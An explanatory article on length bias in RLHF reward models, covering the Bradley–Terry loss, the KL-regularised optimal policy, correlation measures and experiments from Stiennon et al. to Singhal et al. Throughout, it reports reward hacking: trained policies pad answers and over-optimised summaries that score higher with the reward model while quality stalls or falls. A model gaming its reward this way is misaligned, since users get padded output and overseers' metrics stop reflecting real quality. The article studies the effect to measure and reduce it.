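# Length bias in reward models: why longer responses score higher, and what the evidence shows

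## How reward models are trained and what counts as length bias

Length bias in a reward model is a change in a response's score caused by its length rather than the quality of its content. A reward model is usually a fine-tuned language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers use that number in place of human judgement when they train another language model, called the policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the full procedure of training a reward model on preferences and then training a policy to score highly on it.

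If a reward model scores longer responses higher regardless of content, RLHF produces a policy that writes more than it needs to. Most research on length bias concerns this preference for longer responses. However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports signs that a newer reward model, whose training was meant to remove the bias, overcorrects and penalizes length.

### From labelled pairs to a score

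In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered summaries of each Reddit post from several sources, including the current policy, the poster's own summary and a supervised model, meaning a language model they had fine-tuned on example summaries. Paid labellers saw two summaries at a time and picked the better one, which produced a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. To build the reward model, the researchers took a supervised model, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it to predict which summary the labeller had picked. They then shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

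A comparison is thin evidence. The labeller marks one response as better and does not record by how much, or why. To get from such choices to a number, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r and that the chance of winning depends on the scores of the two responses. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write it as

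P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(x, y₁)) turns the right-hand side into σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and two points to 88%. The gap in score is the log-odds of winning, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a win and the chance of a loss.

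Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With y⁺ for the response the labeller chose and y⁻ for the other, the loss is the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes this training as logistic regression on differences in reward.

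Length bias can enter at this step. If the longer response wins somewhat more than half of the training pairs, a reward model that adds a little score for every extra token (a word or piece of a word) predicts the labels better than one that ignores length, so training moves towards it. The loss is the same whether the labellers valued the extra detail or were merely impressed by the length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists verbosity among the surface traits that survive when training compresses many human criteria into one number, and that further optimisation then amplifies.

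The formula uses only differences in score, so the score has no fixed zero. Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as comparisons identifying the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone. A score of 3 for an answer about tax law and a score of 1 for an answer about capital cities therefore do not show which answer is better. Some common ways of measuring length bias don't account for this.

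### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting one. The number β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to the ones the reward model saw in training.

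This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The optimal policy thus reweights responses the starting model could already produce. With β at 0.1, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same 0.1 difference means the higher-scoring response wins only 52.5% of comparisons. A slight preference in the labels can therefore have a large effect on the policy.

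Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the solution, since it multiplies each response's weight by the same factor. Rescaling the scores does change it, because multiplying all scores by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore still produce different policies.

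The other common use of the score, best-of-N sampling, involves no further training. A developer samples N responses to a prompt from a fixed model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, so shifting or rescaling them doesn't change the outcome. If the score is length, best-of-N keeps the longest response. Singhal and colleagues used this as a baseline, with N equal to 8.

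### Correlation, causal effect and justified preference

The statement that a reward model "prefers" longer responses can mean several things, and people who use it often move between them without notice.

Length bias may refer to a correlation between score and length over some collection of responses. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), for instance, plots the scores of 4,000 model outputs against their lengths and finds a strong correlation. But longer responses also differ in other ways. If the longer responses in a sample are more accurate, the scores of a reward model that scores only accuracy will still correlate with length.

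It may instead describe a causal effect, the change in score that would follow if someone altered the length of a response and nothing else. Length bias in the strict sense is this effect. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define it, for length or any other attribute, as an average treatment effect:

average of R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))

Here R is the score, X is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same response with and without the attribute (being long, for example) and otherwise identical. A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions. A language model can write the missing one, but it tends to change other things too; GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, corrected typing errors without being asked. They therefore have the model rewrite its own rewrite back to the original length and compare the two rewrites, so that both include this kind of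 unrequested change.

The researchers tested the double-rewrite method on a case where they knew the answer in advance. They treated a classifier that rates the sentiment of film reviews as a reward model, and resampled the reviews so that long ones were more and more often positive. Length should have had almost no effect on the classifier. A plain comparison of long and short reviews still showed an effect, which grew as length and sentiment became more correlated, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On several high-ranking reward models, the plain comparison then gave a much larger effect of length than the double rewrite did, and the researchers suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

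The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that a rewrite's accidental changes do not depend on whether it lengthens or shortens the response. This is hard to ensure for length, because asking for a longer response tends to add new content and asking for a shorter one tends to remove some. The estimate overstates the effect of length alone if the added content is useful, and understates it if the added content is clumsy padding that the reward model scores lower for other reasons. The result is good evidence that plain correlations exaggerate length bias, but weaker evidence of how much bias remains, and it covers only the models tested.

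A higher score for a longer response may be justified. If a user asks about a drug's side effects, an answer that lists five will be longer than an answer that lists one, and it should score higher. The one-item answer could reach the same length by restating the question and offering further help, but that padding should not raise its score. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the best length for a summary depends on how a reader trades conciseness against coverage. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often favour detailed explanations and sometimes ask for long answers. Zero correlation between length and score is therefore not an obvious target. A reward model that reached it could undervalue answers that are long because they are complete.

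### Measuring the link between score and length

The simplest measure, length heuristic accuracy, is the share of labelled pairs in which the longer response is preferred. It measures bias in the labels rather than in the reward model. At 50%, length does not help predict the label. Singhal and colleagues found 55.7% for WebGPT, a set of human judgements on long answers to open questions; 59.6% for a set built from upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange; and 63.1% for RLCD, a set of dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

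For the reward model itself, researchers correlate score with length. For a pooled correlation, they combine responses to many prompts. For a within-prompt correlation, they correlate score with length among several responses to one prompt, then average the results over prompts. Singhal and colleagues computed within-prompt correlations from sets of eight responses. The two measures can disagree even in sign, as in the following invented example with two prompts and three responses to each.

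| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Australia | 20 | 1.2 |
| Name the capital of Australia | 40 | 1.0 |
| Name the capital of Australia | 60 | 0.8 |
| Explain how vaccines work | 220 | 3.2 |
| Explain how vaccines work | 240 | 3.0 |
| Explain how vaccines work | 260 | 2.8 |

Within each prompt, every extra token lowers the score, and the correlation between length and score is −1. Pooled over all six responses, the correlation is +0.95, because the question that calls for a long answer also has higher scores. Adding two points to each score for the capital of Australia lowers the pooled correlation from +0.95 to −0.16, but it doesn't change any predicted preference or the policy that training would produce. The pooled correlation therefore depends partly on the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores.

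Best-of-3 sampling on these responses keeps the shortest in each group, the 20-token answer and the 220-token answer. Reinforcement learning also shifts probability between responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the one to use for predicting how a reward model will affect a policy. Lamparth and colleagues found cases in which a correction brought the pooled correlation close to zero while the within-prompt correlations turned negative. Averaging the within-prompt correlations can still hide a reward model that favours longer responses on some prompts and shorter ones on others.

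### How a slight tilt in the labels becomes a much longer response

A correlation also doesn't measure how much the score rises with each extra token. That slope, together with β, determines how far the policy moves.

Suppose the longer response wins 56% of the training pairs, close to the WebGPT figure, and is always 50 tokens longer than the other. A Bradley–Terry model whose only input is length fits these labels when the gap in score equals the log-odds, ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. That is about 0.0048 of reward per extra token.

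Suppose next that the starting model's responses to some prompt have normally distributed lengths with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and that β is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each length ℓ by exp(0.0048 ℓ/0.1). Each extra token thus raises a response's relative weight by about 5%, and 50 extra tokens raise it roughly elevenfold. A normal distribution multiplied by an exponential of this kind is again normal, with the same spread and a mean that has moved up by

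slope × variance / β = 0.0048 × 2,500 / 0.1 = 120 tokens

In this example, the average response grows from 200 tokens to 320. Fewer than one in a hundred of the starting model's responses were that long. The reward model predicts that a 320-token response beats a 200-token one 64% of the time, although nobody labelled a pair with a gap of 120 tokens.

Growth in response length is proportional to the slope and the variance, and inversely proportional to β. Halving β doubles the growth from 120 to 240 tokens, while halving the starting standard deviation cuts it to 30. Raising the tilt from 56% to 63% increases it to about 266. With best-of-N, if only length affected the score, the size of the slope would not matter. Best-of-8 would keep the longest of eight responses, on average about 71 tokens above the mean.

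The calculation makes assumptions that don't hold in real training. Response lengths are not normally distributed. They cannot be negative, and they often have a long upper tail, which would increase the growth in length, while a token limit would cap it. The length gap between paired responses also varies, and a fit to varied gaps would give a different slope. The example attributes the whole 56% to length itself, although part of the preference for longer responses may reflect fuller content that a real reward model can detect. The calculation also describes the optimum, so a training run that stops early would produce only part of the growth.

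The remaining assumption is that length is independent of everything else the reward model scores. Without it, the formula that Lamparth and colleagues give for several correlated features implies that mean length changes by the covariance between length and total score among responses to the same prompt, divided by β. A reward model that scores only accuracy, with no length bias, can therefore still make responses longer. If its scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.4 with length, and length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.3 × 50 = 6. At a β of 0.1, the average response then grows by 60 tokens. A reward model that rewards padding could produce the same growth. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to examine what the extra tokens contain, or change the length of a response while keeping its content the same.

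## Longer outputs noticed as a side effect, 2020 to early 2023

The first large projects that trained language models on preferences judged success by how often people or other evaluators preferred the new model's output to an alternative. Length came up, if at all, as a complication in interpreting those win rates. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who worked on summarizing Reddit posts, tried to estimate how much of their improvement came from length.

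### Summaries near the top of the permitted range

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Stiennon and colleagues started with an existing collection of about 3 million such posts and kept 123,169 whose summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens. They defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. They chose the narrow range to limit the effect of length on quality. It also left enough overlap in length between human and model summaries to compare them at equal length.

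The researchers hired labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, paid them by the hour and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Before comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the post. On a subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The instructions listed six qualities in descending order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Because conciseness came fifth, a labeller who followed the list had good reason to choose a longer summary if it captured more of the post.

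The policies trained on these judgements wrote summaries towards the upper end of the range. The researchers give no average length for the Reddit summaries, but they do for summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, which the same models wrote without any training on news. Labellers rated the news summaries on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
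|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 1.3 billion parameters | 138 | 4.26 |
| Policy, 1.3 billion parameters | 166 | 4.86 |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| Policy, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 |
| Highlights from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |

After preference training, summaries were 20% longer at the smaller model size and 38% longer at the larger one. Stiennon and colleagues attributed the longer Reddit summaries to the labellers, who tended to prefer longer summaries within the token limit. Labellers also rated the Reddit summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence. The preference-trained models beat the supervised models on all three, with the largest margin on coverage, which benefits most directly from extra length.

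### Correcting the win rates for length

Labellers chose the larger policy's summaries over the posters' own roughly 70% of the time. To estimate the rate at equal length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons. It predicts the winner from the identity of the two models and the logarithm of the ratio of the summary lengths. In symbols,

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + c · log(ℓ_A/ℓ_B))

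where q is a number fitted for each model (the human posters count as one), ℓ is the length of a summary, and c is the advantage that comes with length. The regression can separate c from the q values because lengths vary from post to post. The policy's summary is sometimes much longer than the poster's and sometimes about as long, and the difference in win rate between those cases determines c. Setting the log ratio to zero then gives the predicted win rate at equal length, σ(q_A − q_B).

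The correction lowered the policy's win rate by about 5%, to about 65%. Differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the policy and the supervised model of the same size. The policy did better than that supervised model at every summary length the researchers examined, so length alone does not account for the gain.

A drop from 70% to 65% is a change of 0.23 in log-odds. If the policy's summaries were typically 25% longer than the posters' (an invented figure), c would be about 1. A model that wrote 25% more than an equally good model would then win 56% of the time.

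Because c also includes the effect of any useful content that made a summary longer, the corrected figure is not a pure measure of quality.

The regression also applies the same c to every model, which the news ratings suggest is a rough approximation. For those ratings, the researchers estimated the effect of length separately for each source. Every 100 extra characters went with a rise of 0.14 points for the sites' highlights, 0.38 for the larger supervised model and 0.87 for the larger policy. That policy scored 0.84 points above the supervised model and wrote 48 more characters. Those characters would account for 0.18 points, about a fifth of the gap, at the supervised model's rate, or 0.42 points, half of the gap, at the policy's own rate.

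Another comparison on the news articles, with no trained model involved, shows how the effects of length and content can be hard to separate. Labellers rated the first three sentences of an article at 6.23 and the site's highlights at 5.54, but the opening sentences were also one and a half times as long. Stiennon and colleagues predicted that opening sentences of the same length as the highlights would be rated 5.68, so length would account for about four-fifths of the difference. They then read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labellers had favoured the opening sentences by three points or more. In 13 of them, the highlights omitted a key point of the article. A regression on length would attribute some of the effect of these omissions to length.

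### Early tests of the reward models

These corrections all concern people's choices, but a reward model could still place more weight on length than the labellers did. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by having labellers revise existing summaries to improve them. Other labellers then compared each revision with the original without knowing which was which.

When the revision was longer, the larger reward model scored it above the original 89.2% of the time, and people preferred it 88.6% of the time. When the revision was shorter, the rates were 66.0% for the reward model and 76.2% for people. (These figures come from an appendix; the main text of the paper gives 62.6% and 76.4% for the shorter revisions.) The researchers concluded that their reward models were "biased towards longer summaries". General inaccuracy is a poor explanation, since the reward model's rate was close to people's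 on the longer revisions and lower only on the shorter ones. But a revision changes content as well as length, and the reward model may have been worse at recognising improvements made by cutting.

One small test came close to changing length alone. The researchers paired a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller reward model scored the single title higher in 84.6% of cases. The larger model generally agreed with labellers more often, but it scored the single title higher in only 58.4% of cases and the repeated title higher about two times in five.

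In a related test on a forum for embarrassing stories, they added the irrelevant question "What should I do?" to human-written summaries. This time the smaller reward model did worse, scoring the version with the added question higher in 65.7% of cases, against 25.5% for the larger one. Neither test measured how much the score rose per token, and repeating a title, as in the earlier test, makes a summary odd as well as long.

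The team also trained policies against an earlier reward model while relaxing the KL penalty. Labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with their choices. The researchers described the most heavily optimised summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies. One poster had written a single plain sentence about wanting to learn gymnastics, but the policy's version was a much longer series of misspelt complaints about "logistics reasons". Because the summaries developed many other faults as they grew longer, these samples cannot show how much of the decline came from length.

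### WebGPT, Anthropic's assistant and AlpacaFarm

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions by searching the web and quoting passages as references. Labellers preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to those of human demonstrators using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The paper does not report answer lengths from before or after preference training, or correct these win rates for length.

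Their labelling instructions were likely to favour longer answers. Labellers were to consider, in descending order of priority, whether an answer contained unsupported information, whether it dealt with the core question, whether it offered additional helpful information, how coherent it was, and, last except in extreme cases, how much irrelevant information it contained. The additional information did not have to answer the question directly. Singhal and colleagues later measured a slight tilt towards longer answers in these comparisons, which is consistent with the instructions.

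In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and, at each turn, pick the more helpful and honest of two responses. The researchers mostly let the workers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, so each worker decided whether a fuller answer was a better one. The paper's introduction does not list output length among its contributions or evaluation metrics. Singhal and colleagues do not cite the paper among earlier work that noticed outputs getting longer.

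One of Anthropic's robustness tests shows how a preference for length could go unnoticed. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed well until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This kind of test exposes errors specific to one half of the data. If workers in both halves tended to prefer longer responses, both reward models would learn that preference, and their scores would rise together.

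In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labellers with AI ones to make such research cheaper. They built 13 simulated annotators from GPT-4 and other models with varied prompts, aiming to reproduce people's stylistic preferences as well as their judgements of quality. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, close to the 66% agreement among the humans. PPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against OpenAI's Davinci003 from 44% to 55%.

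Singhal and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm as one of the projects that noted longer outputs after RLHF. AlpacaFarm's headline win rate is the share of comparisons won, with no adjustment for length; length-controlled win rates came later. The same pool of simulated annotators supplied both the training labels and the evaluation. If those annotators favoured longer responses, training would have pushed the policy towards longer responses, and the evaluation would have counted them as an improvement.

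### Growth in length as an artefact of PPO

Later in 2023, Singhal and colleagues wrote that earlier researchers had noticed the growth in length but "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO". On this view, the reinforcement learning algorithm caused the growth, not the labels or the reward model, so longer outputs would be little evidence of what the reward model had learned.

If this explanation is right, PPO should lengthen responses even when the reward model does not favour longer ones. Best-of-N sampling against the same reward model should not lengthen them in the same way, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Both predictions could have been tested at the time, and both OpenAI teams had the outputs needed to test the second. Nakano and colleagues found that labellers preferred best-of-64 answers to the supervised model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58%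 for PPO answers. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-N with N up to 2,048 and found that, at the same average reward, labellers judged its summaries about as good as those from PPO. Neither team compared the lengths of the two methods' outputs.

Stiennon and colleagues attributed longer outputs to the labellers' preferences, corrected for length, and reported a bias in the reward model itself. Nakano and colleagues did not discuss growth in length. "Dismissed" therefore does not quite fit either paper. It better describes the field's general attitude, in which longer outputs rarely seemed to need a study of their own.

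Such a study would have had to vary length on a large scale while holding content fixed, and the repeated titles were the closest anyone in these projects came to that. Without one, the available figures could be read in several ways. For example, on pairs of Reddit summaries from the larger supervised model, labellers chose the longer summary 56.9% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher 60.3% of the time. The reward model may have exaggerated the labellers' preference, but the gap could also come from disagreement among labellers. Two labellers disagreed on about three pairs in ten, and random disagreement pulls their rate towards 50%. A reward model always scores a given pair the same way, so it could have produced the higher figure even if it had learned the labellers' average preference exactly.

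## Length as the main source of reward gains in the 2023 experiments

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, first posted in October 2023 and revised in July 2024) examines the growth in response length that earlier teams had mentioned in passing. The researchers trained policies on three sets of preferences and estimated how much of the gain in reward came from longer responses. They then changed one part of the training procedure at a time to find out which part made the responses longer.

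### Datasets, models and the growth in length

The researchers used 19,600 pairs of human-judged answers from WebGPT, averaging 169 tokens per answer, and 100,000 upvote-ranked pairs from Stack Exchange, averaging 236 tokens. They also used 40,000 RLCD pairs of short dialogue replies, averaging 45 tokens, which nobody judged. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the reply it wrote under an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" became the rejected one.

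All the main experiments used LLaMA 7B, Meta's openly available 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), so a PPO run needed two GPUs and 12 to 18 hours. They set the strength of the KL penalty, β, to 0.04. To evaluate a policy, they sampled its responses to 500 held-out prompts per dataset and had 12 of AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which are AI judges, compare them with another model's responses and choose between them.

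PPO made the average response longer on every dataset: from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Token limits affected these figures. The researchers allowed about 256 tokens per response in the evaluation, so almost every Stack Exchange answer must have reached the limit. During training on WebGPT, the limit was only 156 tokens. The policy could learn to keep writing up to that limit, but it had no training on where to stop beyond it. Part of the growth to 230 tokens may therefore be text past the training limit, which the reward model never scored.

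The paper's sample outputs show some of what the extra tokens contained. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the supervised model replied with one sentence about muscle memory. The policy gave much the same reason, but most of its answer was padding about discomfort, fear of injury, personal choice, medical conditions and medication. On a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet can separate, the supervised model wrongly picked paper and plastic cups. The policy's longer answer was better, because it correctly picked iron and aluminium nails and explained why the other options fail.

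### Comparing responses of similar length

The reward models' scores rose with length. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD. A policy could therefore raise its reward by writing more, but it could also have improved in other ways at the same time. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

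non-length gain = Σ (n_b / n) · (average reward of policy in bin b − average reward of supervised model in bin b)

Here n_b counts the outputs of both models in bin b, and n is the total number of outputs.

An invented example with two length bins shows how the calculation works. Suppose the supervised model's short responses score 0 on average and its long ones 1, and that 80 of its 100 responses are short. Its average reward is 0.2. After PPO, short responses score 0.1 on average and long ones 1.1, but now 80 of 100 are long, so the average is 0.9. Of the 0.7 total gain, only 0.1, or 14%, comes from higher scores within each bin, and the rest comes from the shift to longer responses.

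| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share | Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, outputs from before and after standard PPO overlapped little in length, and a length bin with outputs from only one model allows no comparison. The researchers therefore added runs with a stronger KL penalty. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.12, the lengths on WebGPT stayed closer together, and most of the reward gain still came from length. In the first version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues noted that making an answer 40 tokens longer often raised the reward more than PPO did at a fixed length.

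The researchers gave two reasons why the share of reward gain not due to length was higher on Stack Exchange. The supervised model's answers there already averaged 203 tokens, close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more. Answers to technical questions may also depend more on features other than length. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two factors. If the limit is the main reason, a higher limit would have lowered the non-length share.

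The exact shares are less certain than the general pattern. The bins combine responses to different prompts, and as the example of Australia's capital showed, scores for different prompts have no common zero. Suppose the supervised model names the capital in 20 tokens for a score of 1.2 and explains vaccines in 220 tokens for a score of 3.2. After PPO, the policy writes 220 tokens for both and scores 2.0 and 3.2. Neither score has fallen, but the average in the 220-token bin has dropped from 3.2 to 2.6, so the calculated non-length gain is negative. Mixing prompts in this way could have pushed the WebGPT figure towards zero.

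The total gains are also uncertain. The average rewards reported elsewhere in the paper for the same models imply gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10, not the 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 in the table. More fundamentally, the method attributes to length everything that changes when a response grows, including any useful content in the added sentences, so a share of 2% does not mean that 98% of the gain was padding. But the within-prompt correlations, which do not depend on comparing scores across prompts, also point to a close link between length and reward.

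### A reward for length alone

The researchers next replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

The length-only reward is 1 when a response has exactly L tokens and falls by 1/L for every token above or below that. The 2023 experiments set L to 156 on WebGPT, 250 on Stack Exchange and 120 on RLCD, values that let responses grow without becoming too long. They also tested this reward without a KL penalty. As a control, they sampled eight responses from the supervised model and kept the longest.

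In the table below, each cell gives the win rate against ordinary samples from the supervised model, followed by the average length in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
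| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the learned reward models did not convincingly outperform a simple heuristic.

The first version of the paper also compares the two kinds of PPO directly. Policies trained on the length reward beat those trained on the learned reward in 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, 43% on Stack Exchange and 48% on RLCD. The Stack Exchange result is more than three standard errors below 50%. Training on the learned reward there therefore improved responses in some way beyond length, even though the two policies had nearly equal win rates over the supervised model, 58% and 59%.

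The longest-of-eight control tests whether the AI judges reward extra tokens alone. If they did, the longest samples should have done at least as well as the shorter outputs of the policy trained on length. On WebGPT, the longest samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons with ordinary samples, while the policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The gap was wider on RLCD, so training on length must have changed more than the number of tokens. On Stack Exchange, the control did about as well as either kind of PPO, so length alone could explain the improvement there.

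Surprisingly, the length-only reward improved content, even though it carried no information about content. According to the formula for the optimal policy, such a reward changes how often each length occurs but not the mix of responses at any given length. Longest-of-eight sampling also leaves that mix unchanged. PPO stopped well short of the optimum. With the target length L at 156 tokens and β at 0.04, each additional token up to the target should multiply a response's relative weight by exp(1/(156 × 0.04)), or about 1.17. Given how much the supervised model's lengths varied, that is enough to bring the average close to 156 tokens, but the policy averaged only 118. The improvement must therefore have come from the path PPO took through the model's parameters or from a better distribution of lengths across prompts.

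The researchers suspected that the KL penalty mattered. Repetitive filler is unlikely under the supervised model, so the penalty discourages it, and adding description may reach the target with a smaller penalty. Consistent with this explanation, runs without the penalty produced much longer outputs with lower win rates on WebGPT and RLCD. The researchers did not examine the content systematically, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

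The length reward also benefited from human judgment, because the researchers chose a reasonable target length for each dataset, while the learned reward had no such ceiling. Equal win rates do not show that the two rewards produced the same behaviour. On WebGPT, the two policies had about the same win rate, but one wrote almost twice as much as the other.

### Is PPO responsible?

In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues test whether PPO lengthens responses even when the reward model does not favour length. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, in which people chose the less harmful response. Its scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is usually harmless. PPO against this reward model did not lengthen the outputs, although they eventually started to look strange in other ways.

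A second test compares PPO with best-of-N sampling. Dubois and colleagues reported that their supervised model's outputs averaged 278 characters. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 samples raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it to 637. (They give the last figure in tokens, apparently by mistake, since they capped outputs at 300 tokens.) Selection by the reward model thus produced most of the increase seen with PPO, without changing the policy. The comparison is not exact, because they sampled best-of-N outputs at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied.

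Singhal and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Average response length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Responses can therefore grow without PPO, and the harmlessness run suggests that PPO doesn't always make them longer.

Details of the algorithm could still affect how far a policy exploits the reward model's preference. The researchers tested four changes to PPO:

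- They tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values kept the policy from learning.
- They added a length penalty, (1 − len(y)/N) · s, to the reward, where N is roughly the supervised model's average length and s is a running standard deviation of the rewards. A response twice as long as N loses one standard deviation.
- They rescaled the rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by s.
- They omitted responses more than 24 tokens longer than N from the training updates and put randomly chosen responses from the same batch in their place.

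Each cell below gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
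| Omitting long outputs | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

A run failed if its reward did not rise during training. Every successful run still produced longer responses than the supervised model, and its reward was lower than with standard PPO. When the researchers repeated the analysis by length bins, the balance between length and other features had hardly changed. They concluded that the changes to PPO limit how far the policy moves but barely alter its direction.

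The theory in the first section predicts this for two of the changes. A stronger KL penalty shrinks every shift in the policy, whether or not it involves length. Reward scaling has a similar effect, because dividing the scores by s is equivalent to multiplying β by s.

The failures are harder to interpret. The researchers took them as further evidence that PPO relies on length, but some of the constraints were severe. On Stack Exchange, the omission method discarded any answer longer than 224 tokens, and the supervised model's answers already averaged 203, so training must have lost many ordinary answers along with the excessively long ones.

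On WebGPT, reward scaling cut the average response from 230 tokens under standard PPO to 128, and the judges rated the two sets of outputs about equally. The scaled run kept 57% of the gain in reward with 22% of the extra tokens. Most of the length added by standard PPO raised the score without making the answers noticeably better, at least in the judges' view.

### Changing what the reward model learns

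Since changes to PPO had not removed the dependence on length, the researchers turned to the preference data. In all three datasets, the longer response was preferred more than half the time, as the length heuristic accuracies showed. The simplest remedy is to balance the data, so they grouped pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if the preferred response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded pairs at random from the larger group until the two groups were equal in size. In the balanced data, the difference in length alone no longer predicts which response was preferred.

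Random pairing adds examples instead of removing them. The researchers took a prompt with its rejected response and labelled that response as better than the chosen response to a different prompt. For instance, a poor explanation of vaccines is labelled as better than an excellent answer about tax law if the question was about vaccines. The reward model has to learn whether a response fits the prompt, because fluent or elaborate writing is of little help in predicting these labels. These pairs added 25% more data. They may also directly counter length bias, since chosen responses tend to be longer and are always labelled as worse in the added pairs.

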